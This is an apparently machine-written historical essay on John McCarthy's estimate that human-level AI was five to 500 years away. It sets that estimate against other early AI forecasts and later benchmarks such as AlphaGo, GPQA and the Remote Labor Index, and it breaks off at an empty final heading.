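# John McCarthy's estimate that human-level AI is five to 500 years away

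## McCarthy and the early predictions of machine intelligence

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence and spent most of his career trying to create it. By 1977, he was telling people who asked that human-level AI might be five years away or 500, because it needed ideas that nobody yet had. The estimate is odd because it rules out very little, while other founders of the field had named particular decades, and sometimes single years.

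McCarthy trained as a mathematician and took his doctorate at Princeton in 1951. In August 1955, as an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, he led the writing of a proposal for a summer workshop there, with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from that proposal. In 1958 he began work on Lisp, which soon became the usual programming language of AI research. He moved to Stanford University in 1962 and founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with funding from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research funder in the US Defense Department. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes him as "always modest about his assessment of progress in AI", but "always" is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's own recollections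 of the 1950s and 1960s.

McCarthy defined human-level AI as programs that are as good as people at solving problems and achieving goals in the world. The definition comes from *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, which also defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Programs are judged by what they achieve, so they need not work like a brain or pass for a person. McCarthy accepted that a machine that could convince a knowledgeable judge it was human (the Turing test) would certainly be intelligent, but he thought a machine might be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one.

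McCarthy admitted that nobody had a definition of intelligence that didn't depend on comparison to humans. He thought intelligence consisted of many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. In his view, the programs of the time had an uneven mix of these mechanisms, so they could do some things that children learn only as teenagers but not others that two-year-olds can do. If some of the missing mechanisms are still unidentified, forecasters cannot measure the distance left to human-level AI and divide it by the speed of progress, as they could if progress ran along a single scale.

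### The dated predictions

McCarthy (2004) recalled in a set of lecture slides that all the early AI researchers aimed for human-level AI, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims began only in the 1970s. Some of those early researchers predicted when they would reach their goal. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reviewed the original texts of many such predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it.

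Herbert Simon, who had built one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, said in a 1957 talk that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no year for this, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he made his often-quoted prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It was part of a forecast about jobs, in which he argued from comparative advantage, the economic doctrine that each party ends up with the work at which it is relatively best. He expected people to keep the jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unscripted problem solving, and dealing with other people face to face.

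Muehlhauser takes this context as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI. That may be right, since the exceptions read like a list of things machines would be bad at. But the context also fits a literal reading. Comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so Simon could consistently hold that machines would be able to do all human work and that employers would still find it cheaper to leave some of it to humans. He qualified the first claim with "technologically" and the second with "economically".

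The British mathematician I. J. Good named more dates than anybody, and his estimates changed over time. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would come within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosive development of science in 1978, a date he gave without a margin of error. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he wrote only that an "ultraintelligent machine", able to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was more probable than not within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, plus or minus ten years.

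The guesses have slightly different targets, so they can be compared only roughly, but Good's central date was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970. Like McCarthy's later range, Good's first guess extends by a ratio in both directions. The far end of Good's range was two and a quarter times the near end, compared with a hundred times for McCarthy's.

Minsky's predictions were vaguer for most of the 1960s. In 1961 he thought that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In November 1970 a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach attributed a famous, much shorter estimate to him. It quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", which would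 reach genius level within months. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up".

There are good reasons to believe him. As Muehlhauser points out, Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot his article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described Shakey as nearly fit to roam the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky may still have said something like it, but the quotation is poor evidence of what he or anyone else in the field expected. The same goes for Darrach's report that Minsky's colleagues commonly estimated 15 years instead.

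The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider gave a much looser estimate in 1960, the same year as Simon's estimate of twenty years. His paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" argued that people and computers should work as partners until machines could think by themselves. A group studying the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but said the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He could leave the date so open because his argument didn't depend on it, since the partnership would be worth building even if it was used for only ten years.

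McCarthy knew Licklider well. He had consulted for Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Licklider worked. After moving to ARPA, Licklider gave McCarthy his first small contract for AI research at Stanford. It is not known whether one of them got the figure of 500 from the other.

Quotable remarks by famous people are a bad sample of a profession's views, but there is one survey to compare them with. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a survey, taken the year before, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years and 42% chose more than 50 (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. That is well after Simon's date of 1980 and Good's 1962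 prediction of 1978, though Good's later date of around 1994 falls within the range.

The survey's organisers do not seem to have asked how confident respondents were, so it had no place for an estimate like McCarthy's. Someone who was sure that the machine was a century off could have ticked the same box as someone who had no idea, or someone who thought it might take five years or 500. The spread of the answers measures how much the 67 respondents disagreed with each other, not how unsure each of them was.

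### McCarthy's own early hopes

McCarthy was an optimist at first. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a "2 month, 10 man study", and thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, among them getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The blog post *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* cites this passage as typical of the proposal's "absurd optimism", although the blogger was impressed by the rest of the document. Read literally, the passage promises less than its reputation suggests, because an advance on one of these problems would fall far short of a thinking machine.

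McCarthy privately hoped for more. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, an account from October 2006, he wrote that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized at Dartmouth". The following year he explained the thinking behind the workshop to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson in an interview, *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2007). He had heard about Defense Department workshops and supposed that enough clever people in one place would make a lot of progress in a single summer. He told Nilsson that this hope was "very much over optimistic".

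McCarthy was less consistent about why the workshop fell short. In his written account of 2006, he said there were three reasons but listed only two: the Rockefeller Foundation gave only half the money, and the participants all had their own research agendas, which he called the main reason. According to a later report by Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, McCarthy said at a conference that same year that the main reason was that "AI is harder than we thought". If the trouble was money and competing agendas, a better-run workshop might have succeeded, and a forecaster could reasonably try again with a new date. But a new date would be no more reliable than the old one if the problem itself was harder than anyone had understood.

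McCarthy's confidence lasted into the 1960s. At a panel discussion in 1961, he told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's cautious picture of computing was "almost completely false" because it ignored how fast things were changing. Pierce was "not at all converted", and when Minsky then offered bets about what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait to collect.

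A few years later, McCarthy predicted in a funding proposal, his first for robotics at Stanford, that within a couple of years a robot would be assembling a Heathkit, an electronics kit that buyers wired and soldered at home. He recalled the prediction in Aspray (1989), *An Interview with John McCarthy*, and by then nobody had done it. "One only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see," he told his interviewer, which is a good short explanation of early AI forecasting, including his own.

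The evidence for McCarthy's early predictions about human-level AI itself is second-hand. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Moravec studied under McCarthy in the 1970s, so he was presumably repeating what people at the laboratory had told him. Muehlhauser quotes no forecast from those years in which McCarthy himself dated human-level AI, but he guesses that McCarthy's early expectations resembled those of Simon and Minsky. That guess seems fair, given Moravec's report, the Dartmouth hopes and the Heathkit.

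### The 1973 memorandum

By 1973 the ten years had passed and McCarthy was writing very differently. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he defended the field against a damning 1973 survey that the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill had prepared for the British government's research funders, but he also complained about some AI researchers. Every now and then, he wrote, somebody invents a general scheme for intelligent behaviour, believes that any problem will fit it, and publishes predictions of what computers will achieve and when. One of his examples was Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver (GPS). The predictions might have come true if the schemes had been adequate, but they weren't. McCarthy asked researchers to express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

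Lighthill was disappointed that chess programs played only at the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy replied that he would lose a £250 bet if they were no better by 1978, and that he would be disappointed "though not extremely surprised". He thought master-level chess would probably have to wait until researchers found a way to put general patterns of position into programs, and he did not see how to set a date by which they must have solved that problem.

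Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were lacking. Moravec, who worked on computer vision in the same Stanford laboratory, thought the machines were far too slow. He estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second, a million times what the laboratory's computer could do. In 1974 he figured that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply that in about ten years for a few billion dollars. Someone who believes that computing power is the bottleneck can estimate a date from the falling price of transistors, but there is no similar trend for predicting the theoretical breakthroughs McCarthy thought were needed.

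McCarthy had set out his position in May 1973 in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a short memorandum on what ARPA could expect from the field. He opened it completely confident that people would ultimately make machines capable of any intellectual task that humans can do, because intelligence is a mechanism and a computer can carry out any mechanism that people understand. The evidence for this, he remarked, had hardly changed in twenty years. He was equally firm that nobody understood intelligence well enough to draw up a programme of work with a substantial chance of producing it by a set date.

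McCarthy compared the difficulty with that of using the genetic machinery of DNA to produce an artificial animal that has specified properties and breeds true. He added that the two problems were not especially related and that he only wanted to calibrate his estimate. The comparison is still well chosen, because biologists had known the structure of DNA for twenty years by then. They knew that DNA could specify an animal but had no idea how to design one.

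The memorandum treats some AI work as plannable. McCarthy thought that computer vision good enough for useful industrial, consumer and military purposes was probably "within development range", by which he meant that engineers could build it with what they already knew. Vision at the human or primate level was outside that range, as was intelligence in general. A funder can ask for a schedule for work inside the range, but more money for work outside it only pays for more research, which may or may not produce the missing idea by the end of the grant.

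None of this implies that human-level AI was far away, and McCarthy did not say it was. He called progress in the theory disappointingly slow, but no worse than in other slow sciences, such as genetics before the DNA breakthrough. In 1950, three years before the structure of DNA was discovered, no geneticist could have drawn up a plan for discovering it by a given year.

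## The first recorded statements, 1977 to 1987

The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for McCarthy's estimate is a 1977 article. McCarthy's 1973 memorandum had given no number of years. In the article, McCarthy says that future work on AI will require "conceptual breakthroughs", meaning new basic ideas rather than faster computers or more programs of the existing kind. He puts the requirements at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", adds that "you want the Einsteins first", and concludes, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years."

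The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so its managers were funding work on a known principle. McCarthy thought AI still lacked a comparable discovery. If a government funded a large AI project before that discovery, its engineers would be scaling up programs that worked on the wrong principle. Moravec's 1974 plan for a project the size of Apollo had instead started with funding for computing power.

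McCarthy presumably used the decimals to make fun of exact estimates, since a fraction of an Einstein has no literal meaning. They still show roughly what he thought was needed, which was more than one discovery on the scale of Einstein's, followed by much less engineering than the atomic bomb took. The need for such discoveries also helps explain why his range of years is so wide, since nobody can predict when they will be made.

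The 1977 wording comes from a journalist, but a transcript in McCarthy's own files confirms the joke. In *The Real Computer Revolution*, a talk at a symposium in Israel, McCarthy (1979) called it a slogan he had put forward himself. He had declined to talk about AI that day, and an audience member, J. Raviv, pressed him on what benefits the research had brought. McCarthy conceded that the practical benefits were minimal so far and expected the field to remain in basic research for a long time. He said some people wanted to stop because twenty years had produced nothing of great practical importance, and asked whether anyone should have said that about genetics twenty years after Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, when the subject had not really started. He then gave the slogan without attaching any years to it, this time ending with "it would be best to have the Einstein before the Manhattan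 Project".

In a longer version that circulates online, the recipe also includes two Maxwells and five Faradays, after the physicists who worked out electromagnetism. This version appears in BBVA OpenMind's popular profile *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, which dates it to 1978 and gives no source. McCarthy may well have varied the joke, but the setting is doubtful. The profile describes him as resigned and giving up his ideal of AI near the end of his research career, yet he was still working on commonsense reasoning in 1987. The longer version also leaves out the point of the joke, the instruction to get the Einsteins first.

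In Israel, Raviv also asked McCarthy whether a friend in AI had been irresponsible to tell him in 1964 that a robot would be delivering mail in the suburbs within ten years. McCarthy did not think so. He offered his own Heathkit prediction as an example of how an honest estimate goes wrong when the forecaster misses some of the difficulties or misunderstands what the job requires.

The robot work was harder than McCarthy had expected, but he also blamed himself for not understanding that a scientific laboratory takes ten years to develop. Robotics had begun, he said, with "dilettantes like me" and with people who had disliked the other sciences they tried. McCarthy therefore did not attribute all of AI's delays to the lack of an Einstein, since the time it takes to develop a laboratory has little to do with missing ideas, and a patient funder could have allowed for it.

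### The household robot

The fullest early record of the five-to-500 range concerns housework. In the summer of 1977 Quasar Industries, a small company in Rutherford, New Jersey, announced that it would soon sell a household robot for $4,000. Blakeslee (1977) described the affair in a Stanford University press release dated 11 November. The company was touring shops with a talking model called Sam Strugglegear, which it said understood 4,000 words. Researchers from Carnegie-Mellon University went to see it in a Pittsburgh department store. They found that covering its faceplate did not change its behaviour, and that a man in a blue suit about ten feet away muttered into his hand whenever it spoke.

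McCarthy told Blakeslee that opinions in the field differed on how far away human-level AI was. "I tend to hedge by saying it will take between five and 500 years," he said. He added, "If you ask me to center it, I would say 40 years." He did not give a central estimate on the other occasions in these years.

The words "I tend to" suggest that by November 1977 McCarthy was already giving this answer regularly. He also called it a hedge, so he wasn't presenting it as a calculation. The 40 years would have ended in 2017. Forty is much closer to 50, which is ten times the lower end of his range and a tenth of the upper end, than to the midpoint of about 250. McCarthy evidently didn't think human-level AI was as likely to arrive in the fifth century as in the first.

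He was talking about a machine that could do housework safely. The basic problems he listed for this seemingly more modest goal were much the same as those for human-level AI. Researchers had to find out how to make computers recognise patterns in a noisy environment, what common sense knowledge about the world consisted of, and how to represent it. He pointed out that a household robot must not mistake the baby for part of a stack of pillows.

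Newspapers did not always include McCarthy's range. Kleinfield (1977), in a *New York Times* News Service story of 4 December, quoted him calling the Quasar robot "a preposterous fraud" and reported that he and others did not think a household robot possible "for many years". The story did not mention that McCarthy had just said human-level AI could be as little as five years away.

According to Muehlhauser, another article, in 1978, reported McCarthy as saying that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". The Stanford press release gave the same figures on the same subject, so the line very probably comes from the Quasar affair, whether the article's writer used the release or spoke to McCarthy. The article therefore shouldn't be counted as a separate forecast.

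McCarthy set out his technical case that June in *Statement on the State of the Art in Robotics* (McCarthy, 1978). The paper described what a "domestic android" would need and referred back to the press release, but gave no range of years. McCarthy had no doubt that engineers could build the body, though he thought developing it might cost several million dollars, and a single robot arm already sold for more than $20,000. No program could yet recognise the parts of a guest well enough to help him off with his coat, which was one of Quasar's advertised functions. McCarthy considered avoiding children and furniture only "somewhat beyond present achievement", but thought certifying a robot as safe for the home would probably take several more years.

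Common sense was the only item on the list that McCarthy wrote "requires major breakthroughs". A useful robot has to know what to expect if it hears thunder and the windows are open, and he called this area very backward. So the wide range for domestic robots seems to come from the same missing ideas as the range for human-level AI. The rest of the list reads like a hard but recognisable engineering project, the kind whose cost McCarthy was prepared to estimate.

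McCarthy had no doubt that the demonstrations were fake, but he ended the statement with a libertarian concern. He was unsure whether the law protected anyone from false claims about a company's future plans, and he did not want the government deciding what people may say they expect to be able to do. He thought it might be enough to make Quasar prove its claims or hold customers' deposits in escrow.

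He was just as sparing with numbers in a draft for *Collier's Encyclopedia* that spring. In *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1978) wrote that all existing programs lacked any general view of the world and of actions and events, and that until a breakthrough came in this area, human-level intelligence outside narrow domains was "far off". This forecast was conditional and would have stopped applying if the breakthrough had come the next year, though it sounds gloomier than five to 500 years. In the late 1970s McCarthy seems to have given the figures to reporters who wanted a date and left them out of his own writing.

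### Minsky's four to 400

Marvin Minsky repeated the remark with different numbers. In a 1981 article about when there might be a "truly intelligent machine", he quoted McCarthy as telling a reporter that it could happen in "four to 400 years". Minsky used the same figures in an interview published in 1997, in which he also disowned the three-to-eight-year forecast that *Life* had attributed to him in 1970. He said he had really believed in "realism" at the time, as summed up by McCarthy's comment that "if we worked really hard" there would be an intelligent system in four to 400 years.

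Muehlhauser, who traced both versions, could not tell whether Minsky was remembering his views of 1970 accurately. There is reason for caution, since the line suited Minsky's purpose by making him look sober when *Life* had made him look reckless. The condition about working really hard is also missing from McCarthy's own recorded versions, and it fits poorly with the joke about Einsteins, in which hard work comes second.

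McCarthy may once have said "four to 400" to a reporter, but the direct records of his own words give five and 500. If Minsky got the figures wrong, the slip hardly matters, because both ranges end at a hundred times their starting number, and that ratio makes the remark memorable.

The only evidence that McCarthy was saying this around 1970 is Minsky's recollection from 27 years later. McCarthy didn't give the range in his 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, where it would have fit naturally. That omission is also weak evidence about whether he was using the range by then, because he left it out of several things he wrote after 1977. He gave it to Blakeslee so casually that it is probably somewhat older than its first appearance in print, but nobody has shown by how much.

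### One Einstein, or a century of genetics

By 1984 companies were selling AI as a finished product. At that year's convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in Austin, Texas, one firm announced in its brochure that it had "built a better brain". McCarthy had just finished a year as the association's president, and the journalist George Johnson found him resting his head on his hands in the exhibition hall.

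In *Machinery of the Mind*, Johnson (1984) recorded McCarthy's reasons for a range of years, though not the range itself. McCarthy said that somebody might have a really brilliant idea any day now, and that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein". He thought AI was more likely to be one of the difficult sciences, like genetics, and could take just as long to understand. Johnson put the time from Mendel's experiments to the discovery of the double helix at about a century.

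If one person's insight could supply the missing idea, human-level AI could be five years away, even though no laboratory work suggests it is close. If AI is like genetics, each discovery mostly shows researchers what they have to find out next, and the work could go on for generations. A forecaster who can't tell which is true has to allow for both. McCarthy leaned towards the second possibility without ruling out the first.

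He also told Johnson that progress had been slower than he'd hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected". He had admitted in Israel that he'd expected more from robotics than he got. Perhaps he meant AI as a whole this time, but his recorded expectations had been more optimistic than the remark suggests.

The first surviving document in which McCarthy himself wrote down the range dates from January 1987. It is a set of typed answers to questions for a two-part interview, *AI: The Second Wave* (McCarthy, 1987). The last question was what he foresaw from AI in the next five to ten years and in the next fifty. He answered that there were conceptual problems nobody had formulated yet. He wrote that when people asked how long it would be before programs had human-level intelligence, he could "only say between 5 and 500 years". He then made the comparison with genetics: "It was 100 years from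 Mendel to the genetic code."

The arithmetic is correct. Mendel published in 1866, and biologists finished working out the genetic code, the rules by which DNA specifies proteins, in 1966. But other scientists ignored Mendel's paper until 1900, so hardly anyone worked on the problem for about a third of that century. AI had no such gap, which might be a reason to expect it to go faster. But genetics needed many good ideas after Mendel's, and McCarthy thought AI researchers had yet to find some of the questions as well as the answers. A single case can't settle how long a science takes, but it does make a century look ordinary, and a reader who finds 500 years absurd may find a century harder to dismiss.

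McCarthy made much tighter forecasts in the same answer. He expected "heuristic classification" programs, which sort cases into categories by rules of thumb, to become economically important in five to ten years, along with industrial robots that could see. He thought a personal adviser, such as a program that suggested combining several errands into one trip, would be feasible shortly. Researchers already had most of the methods for these systems, so they were within what he had called "development range" in 1973.

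He also doubted that there would be household servant robots "before 50 years", that is, before 2037. The interviewer had asked about the next fifty years, which may have influenced his figure. Even so, he had become more pessimistic since 1977, when his middle estimate for the household robot was 2017.

Given this doubt, McCarthy can't have thought the early dates for human-level AI very likely. Programs with human-level intelligence in 1992 would have had 45 years to learn to do the dishes, and he had written in 1978 that engineers could build the robot's body. Five years was apparently the shortest time he wouldn't rule out, and a reporter who wrote it down as one end of a forecast could easily give it more weight than he did.

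## The reply to Kurzweil in 2002 and the Stanford writings of 2004 to 2007

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor of a reading machine for the blind, made the kind of forecast that McCarthy had been refusing to make. In his essay *The Singularity*, for the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil (2001) stood by his prediction from the 1980s that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. He reasoned mainly from computing power. He expected a thousand-dollar computer to equal the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second in about twenty years, and machines to overtake the combined calculations of all human brains around 2030. He thought that by the middle of the century change would be so fast that it would look like a rupture in human history, which he called the Singularity.

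McCarthy's reply, dated 25 March 2002, appears in *Ray Kurzweil* (McCarthy and Sawyer, 2002), Edge's page of responses to the essay. He agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he objected to Kurzweil's "putting a date on it" because reaching it required fundamental conceptual advances. "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years," he wrote, adding that he doubted it would take that long.

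Kurzweil's dates were between 19 and 49 years away when he published them, so they fell within McCarthy's range. McCarthy had given a central guess of 40 years in 1977. He objected to the claim that a trend in computing could justify the dates, and he would presumably have objected just as much to a prediction of 2300 based on the same trend.

McCarthy was also annoyed. He called Kurzweil's predictions "cheerleading" by someone who was not working on the technical problems, and said Kurzweil joined Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler in this. The criticism was harsh on Moravec, who had worked on those problems in McCarthy's laboratory.

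McCarthy also denied that progress was accelerating. He thought 19th-century inventions such as railways, the telegraph and anaesthesia had changed people's lives more than 20th-century ones. His test was to imagine a month without each century's inventions, and he thought people would find it much less stressful to give up the 20th century's. This is a good test of what matters in daily life, but it doesn't address Kurzweil's main evidence, which was the real growth in computing power. Neither the test nor the growth in computing power measures how fast the theory of intelligence is advancing.

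Kurzweil had anticipated the point about missing ideas in his essay, where he answered the complaint that fast computers would be useless without the right software. He expected researchers to copy the software from the brain. He wrote that scanning was improving exponentially and that within 30 years there would be a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of every region. He added that the design could not be impossibly complicated, since the human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

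The genome argument limits how long the answer can be, but not how long people will take to find it. Einstein's equations for gravity fit on one line, but nobody in 1890 could have used their length to predict when he would write them down. McCarthy thought that imitating the brain would eventually work. *From Here to Human-Level AI*, his paper from the late 1990s, describes a race between that approach and his own, which was to study the problems the world presents and program solutions to them. But he thought that imitating the brain also depended on theoretical and experimental success in psychology and neurophysiology. If he was right, copying the brain would still require new ideas from those sciences.

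*The Law of Accelerating Returns* implies a better reply. Kurzweil argues there that when one method has exhausted its potential, a fundamentally different one replaces it and exponential growth continues. New ideas would then arrive roughly on schedule, even if nobody could say what they would be. This had happened in computing hardware when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But engineers could measure hardware in calculations per second, so they knew when one method was nearing its limits and whether the next was better. AI researchers had no such measure of how close a program was to human intelligence.

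### The bet on this century

Two years later McCarthy put the disagreement on his lecture slides. McCarthy (2004) asked whether there was a "Moore's law" for AI, similar to the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and answered "No." He next asked when human-level AI would arrive and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He then asked whether more of the same would be enough, such as computers a thousand times faster, more facts in a database, or "bigger neural nets", and again answered "No."

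In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop, and the five original participants who attended gave their views on the next fifty years. McCarthy said human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then, while Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Trenchard More considered it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination. Kurzweil, who also attended, was confident that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. McCarthy was thus among the more optimistic of the original participants, even though his estimate extended to 500 years.

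The range appeared in a journal the following year, in the abstract of *From here to human-level AI* (McCarthy, 2007), a later version of the 1990s paper. McCarthy wrote that human-level AI would be achieved, but that no one could reliably predict when, because new ideas were almost certainly needed. He said it might take five years or five hundred, and added, "I'd be inclined to bet on this 21st century." The abstract of the earlier version included neither the range nor the bet.

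He sounded less hopeful in his interview with Nilsson that September. He said that logic and neural networks had both raised hopes of quick success and had both disappointed people, so human-level AI was "quite likely to be a long term proposition". He had read the AI chapter in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and found that it consisted mainly of references to demonstrations. He told Nilsson that short-term success might or might not come, but that if it did, it wouldn't be due to Kurzweil.

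These statements are compatible if "long term" means several decades. It is unclear how confident he was, because "inclined to bet" could mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty.

McCarthy's question-and-answer page *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* gives no range of years, though people often link the five-to-500 range with it. He began the page in November 1996 and was still revising it in November 2007. Its answer on timing refers to the need for fundamental new ideas and concludes that the date "cannot be predicted". The sources to cite for the range from these years are the Edge reply, the 2004 slides and the journal abstract.

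### Why more of the same would not be enough

McCarthy's argument for the range starts with a distinction between two kinds of situation. In a "bounded informatic situation", a person has decided in advance which facts can matter. McCarthy gave the example of astronomers who calculate orbits with Newton's theory of gravity and ignore the gas escaping from a comet. To include the gas, somebody has to make a new theory. He thought that almost all AI programs, perhaps all, worked only within limits that people had set this way.

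Outside the laboratory there are no such limits. McCarthy called this the "common sense informatic situation" and illustrated it with an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The physics teacher wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But the student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A program grading these answers would need to know about string and janitors, and no programmer could list in advance everything that might be relevant.

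McCarthy thought a program needed several abilities to cope with this. One was nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from incomplete facts and withdrawing it if new facts undermine it. If someone mentions a bird, we can reasonably assume it can fly until they say it's a penguin. In ordinary mathematical logic, a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion, so McCarthy and others had spent decades extending logic to allow this.

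A program also had to absorb new information without a person redesigning it. McCarthy called this "elaboration tolerance" and tested it with variations on an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. One variation, in the 2004 slides, makes one of the missionaries Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. A person adjusts to this at once, but a program written for the original puzzle has no way to represent it.

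McCarthy also wrote in the slides that AI systems must work out the reality behind appearances, just as a person who sees one side of a solid object knows roughly what the back is like. Most learning programs of the time sorted appearances into classes. McCarthy told Nilsson that such programs could not form a new concept like secrecy from experience. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which two people plan a surprise birthday present for a third. They have to know not to discuss it in front of her or leave it lying around.

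McCarthy thought a faster computer would not have supplied any of these abilities, because it would only run the same limited program faster. He had considered the computers of the 1970s fast enough, and he maintained that view on his question-and-answer page.

McCarthy didn't think more stored facts would be enough either. The leading attempt was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense knowledge by hand as statements in logic. McCarthy told Nilsson that he once had someone ask Cyc to plan a dinner. It listed a table and silverware but didn't work out that the diners could share one table while each needed their own silverware. He still thought Cyc had been worth the effort and had brought some progress towards human-level AI. But he wanted facts that a program could use for purposes its authors had not foreseen, and he didn't believe that adding more statements of the same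 kind would produce them.

His case against bigger neural networks was the least developed of the three. He admitted to Nilsson that he didn't know much about machine learning techniques and had mostly looked at what the programs learned. What they learned was indeed very limited in 2007, but McCarthy offered little evidence that much larger networks would have the same limits.

He was also more open to neural networks than the "No" on the slide suggests. In the same 2004 slides, he wrote that approaches imitating biology, including neural nets, "should work eventually" but would have to become more general. He allowed that a learning system might reach human-level performance without giving anyone an understanding of how intelligence works. He also wrote of his own ideas that "most likely they are not enough".

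If human-level AI requires a new idea, a forecaster cannot predict when it will arrive, because anyone who could describe the idea well enough to plan the work would already have most of it. This conclusion assumes that something fundamental is missing, but larger versions of existing programs might be enough.

### Go and science from the Internet

In a short 2005 "manifesto" on the future of AI, McCarthy named playing Go at master level and learning science from the Internet as human abilities that programs of the time lacked.

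The first success was in Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network estimated who was winning. AlphaGo combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves by sampling many possible continuations. Go programmers had developed this method from 2006 onwards.

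McCarthy was right that Go was beyond the methods of 2005, but he was mistaken about which new method it needed. In his 2004 slides, he blamed the weakness of Go programs on the lack of a way to divide a position into parts, analyse each part separately and then work out how they interact. DeepMind never programmed such a method. Its networks took in the whole board and may have learned to divide it up on their own.

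There is no equivalent date for learning science from the Internet. From about 2018, developers trained large language models to predict the next word or word fragment in huge collections of text, much of it from the web. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) tested how much science such models had learned, using graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were hard to answer with a web search. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with half an hour per question and full use of the web. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 39%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored about 78% on the hardest part of the test, compared with 70% for experts with doctorates.

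Exams test what a model knows, which is not quite the same as learning a science. The developers had chosen the text and run the training, whereas McCarthy wanted a program that could revise its own concepts without human help. Still, he would have had trouble maintaining that the ability was missing altogether. Models have since begun to contribute new results. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*

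The Remote Labor Index comes closer to McCarthy's definition of human-level AI, which is about achieving goals in the world. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, where the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

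The index is stricter than McCarthy's definition in one way, because no single person could match the professionals in every trade it covers. It is also narrower, because it includes only work that people can do at a computer, so an agent could pass every project and still be unable to do a physical task such as helping a guest take off his coat.

### Bigger networks or new ideas

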